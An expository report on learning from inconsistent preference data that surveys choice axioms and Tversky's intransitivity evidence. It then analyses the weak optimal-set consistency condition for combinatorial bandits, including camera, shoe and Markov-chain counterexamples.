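# Learning from Inconsistent Preference Data: Optimal-Set Consistency and Other Weakened Assumptions

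## Choices, menus and the ways they can be inconsistent

Learning from inconsistent preference data means working out what people want, or at least what to offer them, from choices that no single ranking of the options explains. The problem comes up wherever a program picks a few products, advertisements or articles to show, watches what people accept, and adjusts what it shows next. Economists have asked since the 1930s which patterns of choice could come from a person who always takes the best option available, and psychologists have run experiments to see whether people choose that way. Much of the vocabulary comes from economics and psychology.

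An *item* is one option, and a *menu* is a set of items offered together. Most methods for learning preferences assume that a person has a fixed ranking of the items and chooses the highest-ranked item on the menu, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Under that assumption, a choice from one menu is evidence about choices from every other menu that contains the same items. If the assumption is false, a method can assign high confidence to a ranking that the person does not have.

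### What consistent choice means

A *choice function* $C$ assigns to each menu $s$ the set $C(s)$ of items that a person might take from it. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) interprets $C(s)$ as the items whose selection an outside observer cannot rule out, so it may contain several items but is never empty. A *preference relation* compares items two at a time by whether one is at least as good as the other. The relation is *complete* if, for every two items, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is *transitive* if, whenever a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, a is also at least as good as c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them.

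A complete and transitive relation amounts to a ranking with ties allowed. The classical theory supplies conditions on $C$ that reveal whether such a ranking lies behind the choices. Two of them are best known by the labels that the economist Amartya Sen gave them:

- *Alpha*: if a person would take an item from a large menu, the person would also take it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The best swimmer in the country is also the best swimmer in her own town.
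- *Beta*: if a person would take either of two items from a small menu, then on any larger menu the person would take both or neither.

Tyson uses a stronger form of beta: if any item of the small menu is a possible choice from the large one, then so is every possible choice from the small menu. Given alpha, the two forms are equivalent. Alpha implies that the item is also a possible choice from the small menu, and the ordinary form of beta then implies that all the other possible choices from the small menu are possible choices from the large one.

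Paul Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference* states the same content in one sentence. He wrote it for shoppers facing prices and budgets. *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) calls one bundle of goods "revealed preferred" to another when the shopper buys it but could have afforded the other. The axiom requires that no two bundles are ever revealed preferred to each other. For menus in general, this means that a person who has taken a and passed over b never takes b from any menu that includes a.

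Tyson proves that alpha and the strong form of beta are together equivalent to the weak axiom, and that they hold exactly when some complete and transitive ranking generates all the choices. With finitely many items, such a ranking exists exactly when each item can be given a number so that the person always chooses an item with the highest number on the menu. Choices from pairs then determine choices from larger menus, since a person who chooses a over b from {a, b} will never choose b when a is available.

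Three items are enough to violate alpha. A shopper who sees a basic camera and a mid-range camera buys the basic one, but buys the mid-range one after the shop adds a professional camera to the display. Because the shopper chose the mid-range camera from the three, alpha requires it to be a possible choice from the original two, and it was not. No ranking fits both purchases, because the first puts the basic camera above the mid-range one and the second puts it below.

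One might object that the shopper learned something from the professional camera, for instance that the shop serves serious photographers. Tyson cites an example of Sen's, titled "Tea or heroin?", to illustrate that a menu can carry information about its items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports that some philosophers dismiss such counterexamples because alpha and beta concern only menu changes that don't affect the person's information. It also expresses doubt that anyone can separate those cases from the rest without relying on criteria of the same type as alpha. The dispute changes little for a learner, since the data contain the same switch either way.

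Missing menus are a more serious limit, because Tyson's theorem assumes that the choice function covers every subset of the items. Suppose a person chooses only from pairs, and takes A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. No two items appear together on more than one menu, so the choices satisfy the weak axiom even though they form a cycle. If the person also chooses from {A, B, C}, a violation is unavoidable, because whichever item they take loses to one of the others in a pair, contrary to alpha. Consumer theory had the same problem. Bossert and Suzumura recount that the weak axiom does not guarantee transitivity with more than two goods, and that Hendrik Houthakker solved this in 1950 with a stronger axiom that also covers chains of comparisons.

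In this report's learning problem, every menu has the same size, k, so no menu lies inside another, and alpha and beta never apply. A usable notion of consistency has to be based instead on how two items compare across the menus that contain both.

### Error, reversals and cycles

People also vary their choices when the menu stays the same. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) starts from the observation that this often happens when someone repeatedly faces the same two options, with no sign of a change in taste. A learner therefore works with an average, the *valuation* $P(a|s)$, which is the expected reward of item a on menu s, for instance the probability that a person accepts a when it appears on that menu. Data that look inconsistent can come from three sources.

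*Random error* can make choices inconsistent without changing the underlying ranking. If a person ranks A above B above C and follows that ranking in any pairwise choice with probability 0.8, one choice from each of the three pairs will form a circle 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 in one direction plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 in the other). If the person answers the questions often enough, the majority choice in each pair settles on the true ranking. Methods for recovering a ranking from contradictory choices rely on this.

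In a *reversal*, the valuations themselves change order between menus, so that $P(a|s) > P(b|s)$ on one menu and $P(a|s') < P(b|s')$ on another. More data make a reversal clearer. The camera shopper is an example if the pattern holds on average.

In a *cycle*, a is valued above b when the two are compared, b above c, and c above a. Economists worry about cycles because of the *money pump*. In Howard Raiffa's version, retold by Bossert and Suzumura, a Mr. Jones prefers property A to B, B to C, and C to A. He owns A and pays an estate agent a small premium to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. He then owns A again but has less money, and the agent can repeat the swaps.

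How cycles relate to reversals depends on menu size. Valuations on a single menu are numbers, which can always be ordered, so a cycle must span several menus. When menus are pairs, any two items appear together on exactly one menu, so reversals are impossible and cycles are the only inconsistency. When menus hold three or more items, any three items appear together on some menu, and at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle must fail there. Ignoring ties, every cycle among three items therefore involves a reversal. A reversal does not require a cycle, because a and b can switch order between menus while every other item stays below both.

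### Fixed rankings and the models that assume them

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Bandits without Total Order for Arms*, give the exact statement of what most learning methods assume. Write a ≤ b if $P(a|s) \le P(b|s)$ on every menu s that contains both. The valuations have a *total order* if two things hold:

1. *Comparability*: for any two items a and b, either a ≤ b or b ≤ a.
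2. *Transitivity*: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c.

Comparability rules out reversals, and the two conditions together rule out cycles. Neither requires an item to have the same valuation in every menu. An item may do well against weaker items and badly against stronger ones, as long as its order relative to any other item never reverses.

The most common model with this property is the *multinomial logit*. It gives every item a fixed utility $v$ and a weight $w = e^{v}$, and the probability that a person takes an item is that item's share of the total weight:

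$$P(a|s) = \frac{w_a}{w_0 + \sum_{b \in s} w_b}.$$

The constant $w_0$ is the weight of taking nothing. Suppose the weights are 4 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 1 for taking nothing. On the menu {A, B}, a person takes A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 2/7. On the menu {B, C}, the probability of taking B rises to 1/2. This change is not an inconsistency, because the ratio between two items' probabilities depends only on their own utilities, so A is twice as likely as B on every menu that has both.

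*Random utility models* are more general. On each occasion item i has utility $U_i = v_i + \epsilon_i$, a fixed part plus noise, and the person chooses the item with the highest total. Yang and colleagues consider the version in which the noise terms are independent draws from the same distribution. (If that distribution is the Gumbel distribution, the result is the multinomial logit.) A swapping argument shows why a total order follows. Suppose $v_a \ge v_b$. For any draw of the noise under which b has the highest total, swapping the noise of a and b gives an equally likely draw. Under the new draw a has the highest total, since it now has b's noise added to a fixed part at least as high. So the person chooses a at least as often as b, whatever else is on the menu.

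The argument fails if the noise differs between items, because even a person who always picks the most valuable item can then reverse how often they choose A relative to B when a third item changes. Suppose A is always worth 2, while B is worth 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. If the third item on the menu is always worth 1, the person picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If the third item is always worth 2.5 instead, they never pick A but still pick B 40% of the time.

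### Evidence that people choose inconsistently

Yang and colleagues motivate their work with a paper from engineering design, MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros (2009), *Preference inconsistency in multidisciplinary design decision making*. Drawing on research in psychology and experimental economics, MacDonald and her co-authors argue that people construct preferences when a decision calls for them, so different contexts and ways of asking can bring out different preferences. Designers commonly assume instead that users' preferences exist before anyone asks about them. The paper gives three examples, each based on a standard method: discrete choice analysis (which infers the weight of each product feature from choices between product descriptions), the comparison of stated with revealed preferences, and the Kano method (which sorts features into those that delight customers and those they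 consider necessary). In the Kano example, people found it easier to imagine being delighted by a feature than needing it.

This supports the idea that preferences shift with context. It is weaker evidence for the inconsistencies defined above, because changing how people are asked does not change the menu, and the examples are closer to reversals than to cycles. When Yang and colleagues cite the paper, they add a cycle in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but that example is their own.

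The classic evidence for cycles is Tversky's experiment with five gambles, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 dollars (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning 4.00 dollars (gamble e). Each step from a to e raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, and the expected value rose from 1.46 to 1.83 dollars. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who chooses this way must have a cycle in their preferences somewhere between a and e.

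Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Participant 1 chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated *weak stochastic transitivity*, the condition that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least half the time. He judged the violation statistically significant for five. One participant later described his method in almost exactly the terms of the hypothesis, yet when the experimenter explained transitivity, the participants were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

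Later researchers have criticized both the statistics and the interpretation. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and when data violate them, the best-fitting values lie on the boundary of the region they define, where the usual chi-square test is not valid. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with a corrected test and found one significant violator instead of five.

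The objection to the interpretation is more interesting for a learner, and comes from Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They imagine an advisor who always meets her student at the place nearest to where she is teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of three days of the week, and the meeting places, ordered from nearest to farthest, rank ABC, BCA and CAB on those days. Over a term, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though she follows a transitive ranking every day.

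A person who switches between rankings in this way still has to obey a constraint. Whenever x ranks above y and y above z, x ranks above z, so

$$P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) - P(x \text{ over } z) \le 1.$$

The advisor just meets it, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. For up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce a set of choice probabilities exactly when they satisfy these *triangle inequalities*. Tversky's participant 1 breaks several of them (0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15 for gambles a, c and e), but Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance alone could easily produce departures of that size in 20 choices per pair. On their test, only one of the eight participants breaks the inequalities significantly. They reran the experiment with 18 people and no screening, on three sets of gambles, and again found one significant violator, who broke the inequalities on two of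 the sets.

That did not end the argument. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, went back to Tversky's data and four replications, and they also report Bayesian results that Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober published in 2014. The verdict on the original eight participants depends heavily on the test:

| Analysis | Condition under test | Violators among the eight |
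|---|---|---|
| Tversky | weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne | weak stochastic transitivity, corrected test | 1 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | weak stochastic transitivity, newer corrected test | 3 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | weak stochastic transitivity, Bayesian | 6 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | triangle inequalities | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | triangle inequalities, Bayesian | 3 |

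Researchers disagree about whether Tversky's pattern replicates. The 2016 paper *Risky decision making* lists three recent attempts that did not reproduce it, while Ranyard and colleagues list five studies that did. No study appears on both lists. In the replications that Ranyard and colleagues review, Bayesian analysis gives strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for a little over 20% of participants.

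The triangle inequalities are the better test of whether people hold circular preferences at a single moment, and there is little evidence that people violate them. For a learner who estimates valuations, however, the relevant condition is weak stochastic transitivity. The advisor's valuations are cyclic, so a learner who assumes a total order will be wrong about her, however rational she is. Weak stochastic transitivity probably fails for a minority of people on gambles that Tversky designed to make it fail, and he wrote that his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. They don't show how often it fails for ordinary products, but relying on a method that breaks down whenever it fails is risky.

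### The learner's problem

The setting that Yang and colleagues study is a *combinatorial bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit", the slot machine whose payout a gambler can discover only by playing. There are n items. In each round the learner offers a menu of exactly k of them, as a web page with k slots to fill would, and sees which items the customer accepts. The *optimal set* $s^*$ is the menu with the highest total valuation. The learner does not know which menu that is, and its score is the *regret*, the total expected reward lost over T rounds by offering other menus:

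$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \sum_{a \in s^*} P(a|s^*) - \sum_{a \in s(t)} P(a|s(t)) \Big),$$

where s(t) is the menu in round t. If customers accept 0.9 items on average from the best menu and 0.7 from the one on offer, each round adds 0.2 to the regret. Low regret requires the learner to try enough menus to find a good one and then to stop experimenting.

How hard this is depends on how much the learner can infer about one menu from another. In the easiest case, each item has the same valuation on every menu. With n = 20 and k = 10, two menus cover all the items, so the learner can observe every item 100 times in 200 rounds. At the other extreme, the valuations on different menus are unrelated. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 items from 20, and the learner has to learn about each menu separately. Offering every menu 100 times would take about 18.5 million rounds. The search could be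 long even if a single offer revealed a menu's valuations exactly. Suppose customers accept each item with probability 0.5 on every menu but one, and with probability 0.6 on that one. The other menus give no clue to which one it is, so the learner would try about 92,000 menus on average before finding it. For fixed k, the number of menus grows in proportion to $n^k$, and Yang and colleagues note that without some further assumption no one can prove a regret bound better than that order.

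The learner has to assume some connection between menus, but a total order is a stronger assumption than the task requires. Yang and colleagues propose *weak optimal-set consistency*, which relates each menu only to the optimal set and allows choices from the other menus to contradict one another.

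## Weak and strong optimal-set consistency defined

*Weak optimal-set consistency* is a single inequality. Yang and colleagues require that for every suboptimal menu s, and every item a that belongs to both s and the optimal set s*,

$$P(a|s) \ge P(a|s^*).$$

An item from the best menu, or optimal set, must do at least as well on any other menu that includes it. If a customer takes at most one item, each item loses some customers to the others. Intuitively, the best menu puts the strongest items together, so each faces stronger competition there than it would elsewhere. The best menu still has the highest total, even though none of its items does better there than on another menu.

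### What the condition leaves open

With six items and menus of three, there are 20 menus and 60 valuations, one for each item on each menu. Three of these are the valuations of the optimal items on s*. The condition sets a lower bound on each of the 27 valuations of those items on other menus. The remaining 30 valuations are of items outside s* and do not appear in the inequality.

The condition also does not relate an item's valuations on any two suboptimal menus. If an optimal item has a valuation of 0.3 on s*, it may have 0.35 on one suboptimal menu and 0.8 on another, regardless of which other items are on each. Two items outside the optimal set may change order from menu to menu, and such an item may even have a higher valuation than an optimal item on the same menu.

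Outsiders do face one limit, which follows from the definition of s* as the menu with the highest total. Writing out that the total on s is below the total on s*, and moving the shared items to one side, gives

$$\sum_{o \in s \setminus s^*} P(o|s) \;<\; \sum_{b \in s^* \setminus s} P(b|s^*) \;-\; \sum_{a \in s \cap s^*} \big( P(a|s) - P(a|s^*) \big).$$

Under the weak condition, the last sum is never negative, so the outsiders on a menu must have a lower combined valuation than the items they displaced had on the optimal set. A single outsider that replaces b must have a lower valuation than b had on s*, but it can still have the highest valuation on its own menu.

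The learner also has to assume at the start that the condition holds, because the condition compares every menu with s*, which the learner is still trying to find.

### From yes/no answers to bounded rewards

The 2021 paper states the condition first for yes/no rewards. It then allows any reward $X_{a,s}$ between 0 and some maximum B, such as the money a customer spends or the minutes a reader stays on an article, and requires

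$$\mathbb{E}[X_{a,s}] \ge \mathbb{E}[X_{a,s^*}].$$

The condition depends only on average rewards. Suppose everyone who sees an article on the optimal page reads it for two minutes, while on another page a quarter of visitors read it for ten minutes and the rest skip it. The averages are 2 and 2.5 minutes, so the condition holds, even though most visitors to the second page ignore the article. Rewards can also be negative. Because all menus have k items, adding the same constant to every reward raises every menu's total equally, which changes neither the optimal set nor the inequality.

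### The strong condition

Yang and colleagues (2021) contrasted the weak condition with a total order. A revised version, *UCB Provably Learns From Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2023), replaces the total order with a different strict condition, called "strong consistent preferences". (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", the learning method analysed in both versions.) This report refers to the new condition as *strong optimal-set consistency* because it is the counterpart of the weak condition.

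It requires a ranking of all the items such that replacing an item with a higher-ranked one always has the same three effects. Let i rank above j, let s′ be a menu that contains j but not i, and let s be the same menu with i in place of j. Then:

1. The newcomer does at least as well as the item it replaced: $P(i|s) \ge P(j|s')$.
2. Every other item does no better than before: $P(a|s) \le P(a|s')$ for each a on both menus.
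3. The menu's total does not fall.

Strong consistency implies weak consistency, and the proof uses only the second and third requirements. By the third requirement, s* must consist of the k highest-ranked items. Otherwise, swapping a higher-ranked outsider for a member would give a total at least as high, and s* would not be the unique best menu. Any other menu s can be reached from s* by replacing the items that are not in s, one at a time. Each swap brings in a lower-ranked item, so by the second requirement the valuations of the items that stay either rise or remain the same. An item in both menus is never replaced, so its valuation on s is at least its valuation on s*.

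The converse fails because the weak condition doesn't restrict swaps between suboptimal menus. When i replaces j, i may do better than j did on one such menu and worse on another, and then no ranking satisfies the first requirement.

How the strong condition relates to a total order is less obvious. Yang and colleagues explain consistent preferences informally as one item being intrinsically more valuable than another on every menu that has both. Their formal definition does not guarantee this, because it never compares two items on the same menu. Take four items ranked A, B, C, D and these valuations:

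| Menu | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | – | 0.65 |
| {A, B, D} | 0.31 | 0.32 | – | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| {A, C, D} | 0.36 | – | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| {B, C, D} | – | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

All six possible swaps meet the three requirements. Yet A is ahead of B when C is present and behind B when D replaces C, as could happen if C mostly takes customers from B. So even the strong condition permits some reversals. A total order rules them out, but it lets an item's valuation change in any direction from one menu to the next. The shoe example below has a total order but violates even the weak condition.

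### Why the standard models satisfy the weak condition

Yang and colleagues claim that three standard models are special cases. This is correct for yes/no rewards, and each case can be proved in a few lines.

With *independent rewards*, each item's valuation is the same on every menu. The optimal set consists of the k items with the highest valuations, and the inequality holds with equality.

In the *multinomial logit*, let W(s) be the total weight of the items on menu s. The customer accepts something with probability $W(s)/(w_0 + W(s))$, which increases with W(s), so the optimal set s* consists of the k heaviest items. Item a has valuation $w_a/(w_0 + W(s))$. Moving from s* to any other menu never increases the denominator, so the valuation of any optimal item that remains rises or stays the same.

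Suppose A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, taking nothing has weight 1, and menus hold three items. On {A, B, C} the denominator is 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 10, and on the other menus it is 9, 8 and 7:

| Menu | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | – | 0.900 |
| {A, B, D} | 0.444 | 0.333 | – | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| {A, C, D} | 0.500 | – | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
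| {B, C, D} | – | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.857 |

The optimal set is {A, B, C}, and each of the three has its lowest valuation in that set. D, which is outside it, also does better against weaker rivals, but this comes from the logit model and the weak condition doesn't require it.

The result depends on using acceptances as the reward. Suppose instead that a shop with logit customers wants to maximize revenue. It sells two coats, A and B, at 100 dollars with weight 1 each, and a scarf, C, at 10 dollars with weight 8. Taking nothing again has weight 1, and the shop displays two items at a time. When both coats are on display, each brings in 100 × 1/3, or about 33 dollars per customer. When a coat is displayed with the scarf, the coat brings in 100 × 1/10 = 10 dollars and the scarf 8. The best menu is therefore the two coats, which leaves out the scarf, the most popular item. Each coat earns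 far less on any other menu, which violates the condition. So although the definition allows any bounded reward, the logit is a special case of it only when every acceptance is worth the same.

The argument for *random utility models* with independent, identically distributed noise is slightly longer, because the option of taking nothing now has a random utility of its own. The essential reason, given by Yang and colleagues, is that the other items on a suboptimal menu have lower fixed utilities v. Comparing noise draws turns this into a proof.

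1. Replace an item with one that has a higher v, and give the newcomer the same noise as the item it replaced. In every draw the newcomer's utility is at least as high as its predecessor's, so a customer who took something before still takes something. The optimal set therefore consists of the k items with the highest v.
2. Compare s* with another menu s that shares item a. Both have k items, so there are as many outsiders on s as there are optimal items missing from it. Pair each outsider with a missing item, which has at least as high a v, and use one noise draw for both.
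3. In every draw, each rival of a on s now has a utility no higher than that of its counterpart on s*. Whenever the customer picks a from s*, the customer also picks a from s.

An outsider and the item it replaces can share a draw without changing the choice probabilities on either menu, because the draws within each menu are still independent and from the same distribution. So P(a|s) is at least P(a|s*). These models also satisfy the strong condition, by the same argument.

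### Correlated tastes

The argument fails when the noise terms are correlated. We can't give an outsider the noise of the item it replaces, because their noise terms may be correlated with a's in different ways. Correlation is common in practice. For example, a customer who likes one running shoe today will probably like another.

Suppose a shop displays two of three products: running shoe A, boots B and running shoe C. Half of the customers would take only B. Another 35% would take either A or C, choosing by a coin flip if both are displayed, and 5% would take only A. The remaining 10% want nothing.

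- On {A, B}, 40% take A and 50% take B, for a total of 0.90.
- On {B, C}, 50% take B and 35% take C, for a total of 0.85.
- On {A, C}, 22.5% take A and 17.5% take C, for a total of 0.40.

The optimal set is {A, B}, but A's valuation falls from 0.40 to 0.225 when C replaces B. C is less popular than B but lowers A's valuation more because it appeals to the same people as A. Each individual's choices are consistent, and the valuations have a total order, with B above A above C on every menu.

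The correlation causes the violation. If customers are still willing to accept A, B and C at rates of 40%, 50% and 35%, but their willingness to accept each item is independent of the others and they choose between two acceptable items by coin flip, then {A, B} is still optimal. A's valuation rises from 0.30 next to B to 0.33 next to C, and B's rises from 0.40 next to A to about 0.41 next to C.

This affects how much the weak condition covers. Yang and colleagues also count *Markov chain* models of choice among its special cases, reasoning that they are random utility models. In such a model, a customer arrives with one item in mind. If it isn't on the menu, the customer keeps moving at random to other items until they reach one that is or leave. These are random utility models in the broad sense, but their noise isn't guaranteed to be independent.

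Suppose a third of customers want A, a third want B and a third want C. If C is not offered, customers who want it switch to A. If A is not offered, half of those who want it switch to C and the rest leave. If B is not offered, those who want it leave. The total valuation is then 1 for {A, B}, 5/6 for {B, C} and 2/3 for {A, C}. A's valuation is 2/3 in the optimal set {A, B} but only 1/3 in {A, C}, so the Markov chain model does not in general satisfy the condition.

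### Is "weaker competitors" a reason or a restatement?

Yang and colleagues (2023) justify the condition by calling the optimal set the most competitive one. Whether this supports the condition depends on what "competitive" means. If the most competitive set is the one in which each item loses the most customers to its rivals, the statement only repeats the inequality. If it is the set that attracts the most customers in total, the optimal set is the most competitive by definition, but the inequality doesn't follow.

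A menu can have a high total because its items are attractive or because they take few customers from one another. The pair of shoe and boots has the highest total for the second reason. Choosing the menu with the highest total tends to favour items that compete little with each other, yet the weak condition requires each of those items to have its lowest valuation on that menu. This is unlikely unless valuations on different menus are related in some way. With six items and menus of three, each item appears on ten menus. If valuations on different menus were unrelated, the chance that all three items on a menu picked in advance have their lowest valuations there would be one in a thousand, and the chance would be smaller still for the menu with the highest total.

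The competition argument supports the condition if the items that attract the most customers also take the most from every rival. This holds in the logit and independent-noise models, where a single number for each item determines both how many customers it attracts and how many it takes from rivals. But those models also rank the items, so the justification is strongest where a learner has the least need for a weakened assumption. When choices reverse or go in circles, justifying the condition requires knowledge of the particular items. The condition is plausible for a display of several similar cameras, but doubtful for a news page that mixes sport, politics and recipes to reach different readers. It is even more doubtful for complementary items, which help each other sell.

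Yang and colleagues see a conceptual link to *submodularity*, the property that an item adds less to a larger collection than to a smaller one. But they note that the two are not directly comparable, because submodularity compares menus of different sizes and their menus all have k items. Assuming diminishing returns is often reasonable, but it does not prove the weak condition.

There is no direct evidence yet on whether the condition holds in practice. Both versions of the paper test the learning method only on simulated customers whose valuations satisfy the condition by construction. A shop with enough records could partially test the condition by checking whether any item on its best-performing menu sells significantly worse on other menus. One such item would refute the condition, provided the best-performing menu really is optimal.

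### Origin and later use

The condition dates from the 2021 preprint, which Yang's web page lists without a journal or conference. The 2023 version appeared at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop on learning from implicit human feedback.

The main later use is in *PRISM*, by Yang, Chen and Sanghavi, two of whom also wrote the original paper. The same conference lists it for 2026. The title stands for "pluralistic reward inconsistency with structural monotonicity", the name of the paper's central assumption. The motivation has moved from product recommendations to aligning AI systems with people who disagree, where different groups may rank the same options differently depending on the context. The new assumption permits intransitive and contradictory feedback, includes the logit and random utility models, and leads to the same regret bounds as the 2023 version, so it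 is probably the weak condition or a close variant. Correlation is a more pressing problem in this setting, because groups with different values are likely to have correlated tastes, meaning that people who accept one option tend to accept others like it.

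## Which reversals and cycles the weak condition allows

The weak condition only requires members of the optimal set to do at least as well on other menus as they do together. Within that limit, valuations can reverse order and form cycles. Below, one item *beats* another on a menu if it has the higher valuation there, and a *member* is an item of the optimal set.

### The camera example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the condition with customers who are looking for a camera. A website suggests three of six products at a time, and each customer accepts at most one. The products are Nikon, Canon, Sony, one called "Digital Camera", Shoes and Keyboard. Five have the same valuation on every menu that includes them: Nikon 0.35, Canon 0.30, Sony 0.25, and Shoes and Keyboard 0.01 each. Digital Camera's valuation is 0.85 minus the total valuation of the other two items on the menu. Yang and colleagues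 explain in the 2023 version that customers want one of the three brands, and some of those who don't see it settle for the Digital Camera.

The optimal set is {Nikon, Canon, Sony}, with a total of 0.90. Every menu with Digital Camera has a total of 0.85, and no other menu exceeds 0.66. The weak condition holds with equality, because the three brands have the same valuation everywhere. Digital Camera's valuation varies fourfold:

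| Other two items on the menu | Their total | Digital Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Nikon, Canon | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Nikon, Sony | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Canon, Sony | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Nikon, and Shoes or Keyboard | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Canon, and Shoes or Keyboard | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Sony, and Shoes or Keyboard | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Shoes, Keyboard | 0.02 | 0.83 |

The order of Nikon and Digital Camera depends on the third item. Nikon beats Digital Camera by 0.35 to 0.20 when the third item is Canon, but Digital Camera beats Nikon by 0.49 to 0.35 when it is Shoes.

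The same numbers contain a cycle:

- Nikon beats Canon on {Nikon, Canon, Sony}, by 0.35 to 0.30.
- Canon beats Digital Camera on {Nikon, Canon, Digital Camera}, by 0.30 to 0.20.
- Digital Camera beats Nikon on {Nikon, Digital Camera, Shoes}, by 0.49 to 0.35.

Digital Camera has the highest valuation on seven of its ten menus. Sony never beats it, and ties with it only when Nikon is the third item. But Sony belongs to the optimal set and Digital Camera does not, so one could not identify the best menu even from a complete record of which item beats which.

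By Yang and colleagues' formal definition, the example violates only comparability, although they state that it also violates transitivity. The definition ranks a at or below b only if a never beats b on any menu, so it leaves Digital Camera unranked against Nikon and against Canon. The remaining comparisons are transitive. The cycle exists because one suitable menu is enough for each step. Transitivity itself would fail only if some item a never beat b, and b never beat c, but a beat c on a menu without b. The weak condition allows this too, for instance among three outsiders.

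The reversal and the cycle can both occur even when every customer follows a fixed ranking, as in this example. Suppose 35% of customers want a Nikon, 30% a Canon and 25% a Sony, and each takes the preferred brand when it is available. If it is missing, they take the Digital Camera, except that in each group, customers amounting to 5% of the total take nothing. Another 1% want only Shoes and 1% only Keyboard. Digital Camera then has a valuation of 0.20 when offered with Nikon and Canon, as before, and 0.45 when offered with Nikon and Shoes.

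### Reversals among members and among outsiders

The three brands never change order in the camera example, but the weak condition would allow them to. Suppose Shoes replaces Sony on the menu, and 10% of all customers switch from Sony to Canon. Canon's valuation rises to 0.40, above Nikon's, which stays at 0.35. Neither brand has fallen below its valuation in the optimal set, and the menu's total of 0.76 is still below the optimal set's. It would stay below as long as Canon's valuation was less than 0.54.

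If Shoes replaces Canon instead, and half of Canon's customers (15% of all customers) switch to Sony, the members of the optimal set form a cycle. Nikon beats Canon and Canon beats Sony on the optimal set, but Sony beats Nikon by 0.40 to 0.35 on {Nikon, Sony, Shoes}. The members' order on the optimal set is therefore a poor guide to their order on other menus.

The camera example has no reversal between two outsiders, since Digital Camera always beats Shoes and Keyboard, which always tie. Such reversals are still the easiest kind to produce. In one simulation, Yang and colleagues generate random valuations for ten items and menus of five. They first draw the valuations on the optimal set. On every other menu, they draw the valuation of each item from the optimal set between its value on that set and 1/5, and the valuation of each outsider between 0 and 1/5. If the menu's total exceeds that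 of the optimal set, they redraw all of the menu's valuations.

This procedure treats any two outsiders on a menu alike, so each is equally likely to beat the other, independently of other menus. Any two outsiders appear together on 56 menus, and the chance that their order is the same on all of them is 1 in $2^{55}$. The weak condition still holds by construction.

### What the condition rules out

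Yang and colleagues do not work out which patterns the condition forbids, but several limits follow directly from the definitions. They all use the previous section's result that the outsiders on a suboptimal menu s must together earn less than the members they displaced earned on s*.

Take a menu with a single outsider o in place of member b. Let a be any remaining member that did at least as well as b on the optimal set. Then

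$$P(o|s) < P(b|s^*) \le P(a|s^*) \le P(a|s),$$

so a beats o. If b was the weakest member, this applies to all the remaining members, and the outsider comes last on its menu. Digital Camera obeys this rule when it replaces Sony, with 0.20 against 0.35 and 0.30. When it replaces Nikon, its valuation only has to be below 0.35. It is in fact 0.30, level with Canon and above Sony, and at 0.34 it would beat both.

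When a menu has several outsiders, the condition limits only their total, so one outsider can account for nearly all of it. When Digital Camera and Shoes replace Canon and Sony, they must earn less than 0.55 together. Digital Camera alone earns 0.49, which is enough to beat Nikon. An outsider can beat the strongest member only if another outsider is on the menu, because a lone outsider must earn less than the member it replaces did.

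There is also a limit that protects an item on every menu. Let $V^*$ be the total of the optimal set, and suppose member a contributes at least half of it. On any other menu s that contains a, the total is below $V^*$ and a earns at least $P(a|s^*)$. The rest of the menu therefore earns

$$\sum_{b \in s,\, b \ne a} P(b|s) \;<\; V^* - P(a|s^*) \;\le\; P(a|s^*) \;\le\; P(a|s).$$

Item a earns more than all the other items on the menu combined, so no item can beat it and it cannot belong to a cycle. If Nikon had 0.50 on the optimal set, and Canon and Sony had 0.20 each, no valuation that satisfied the condition could put Digital Camera above Nikon.

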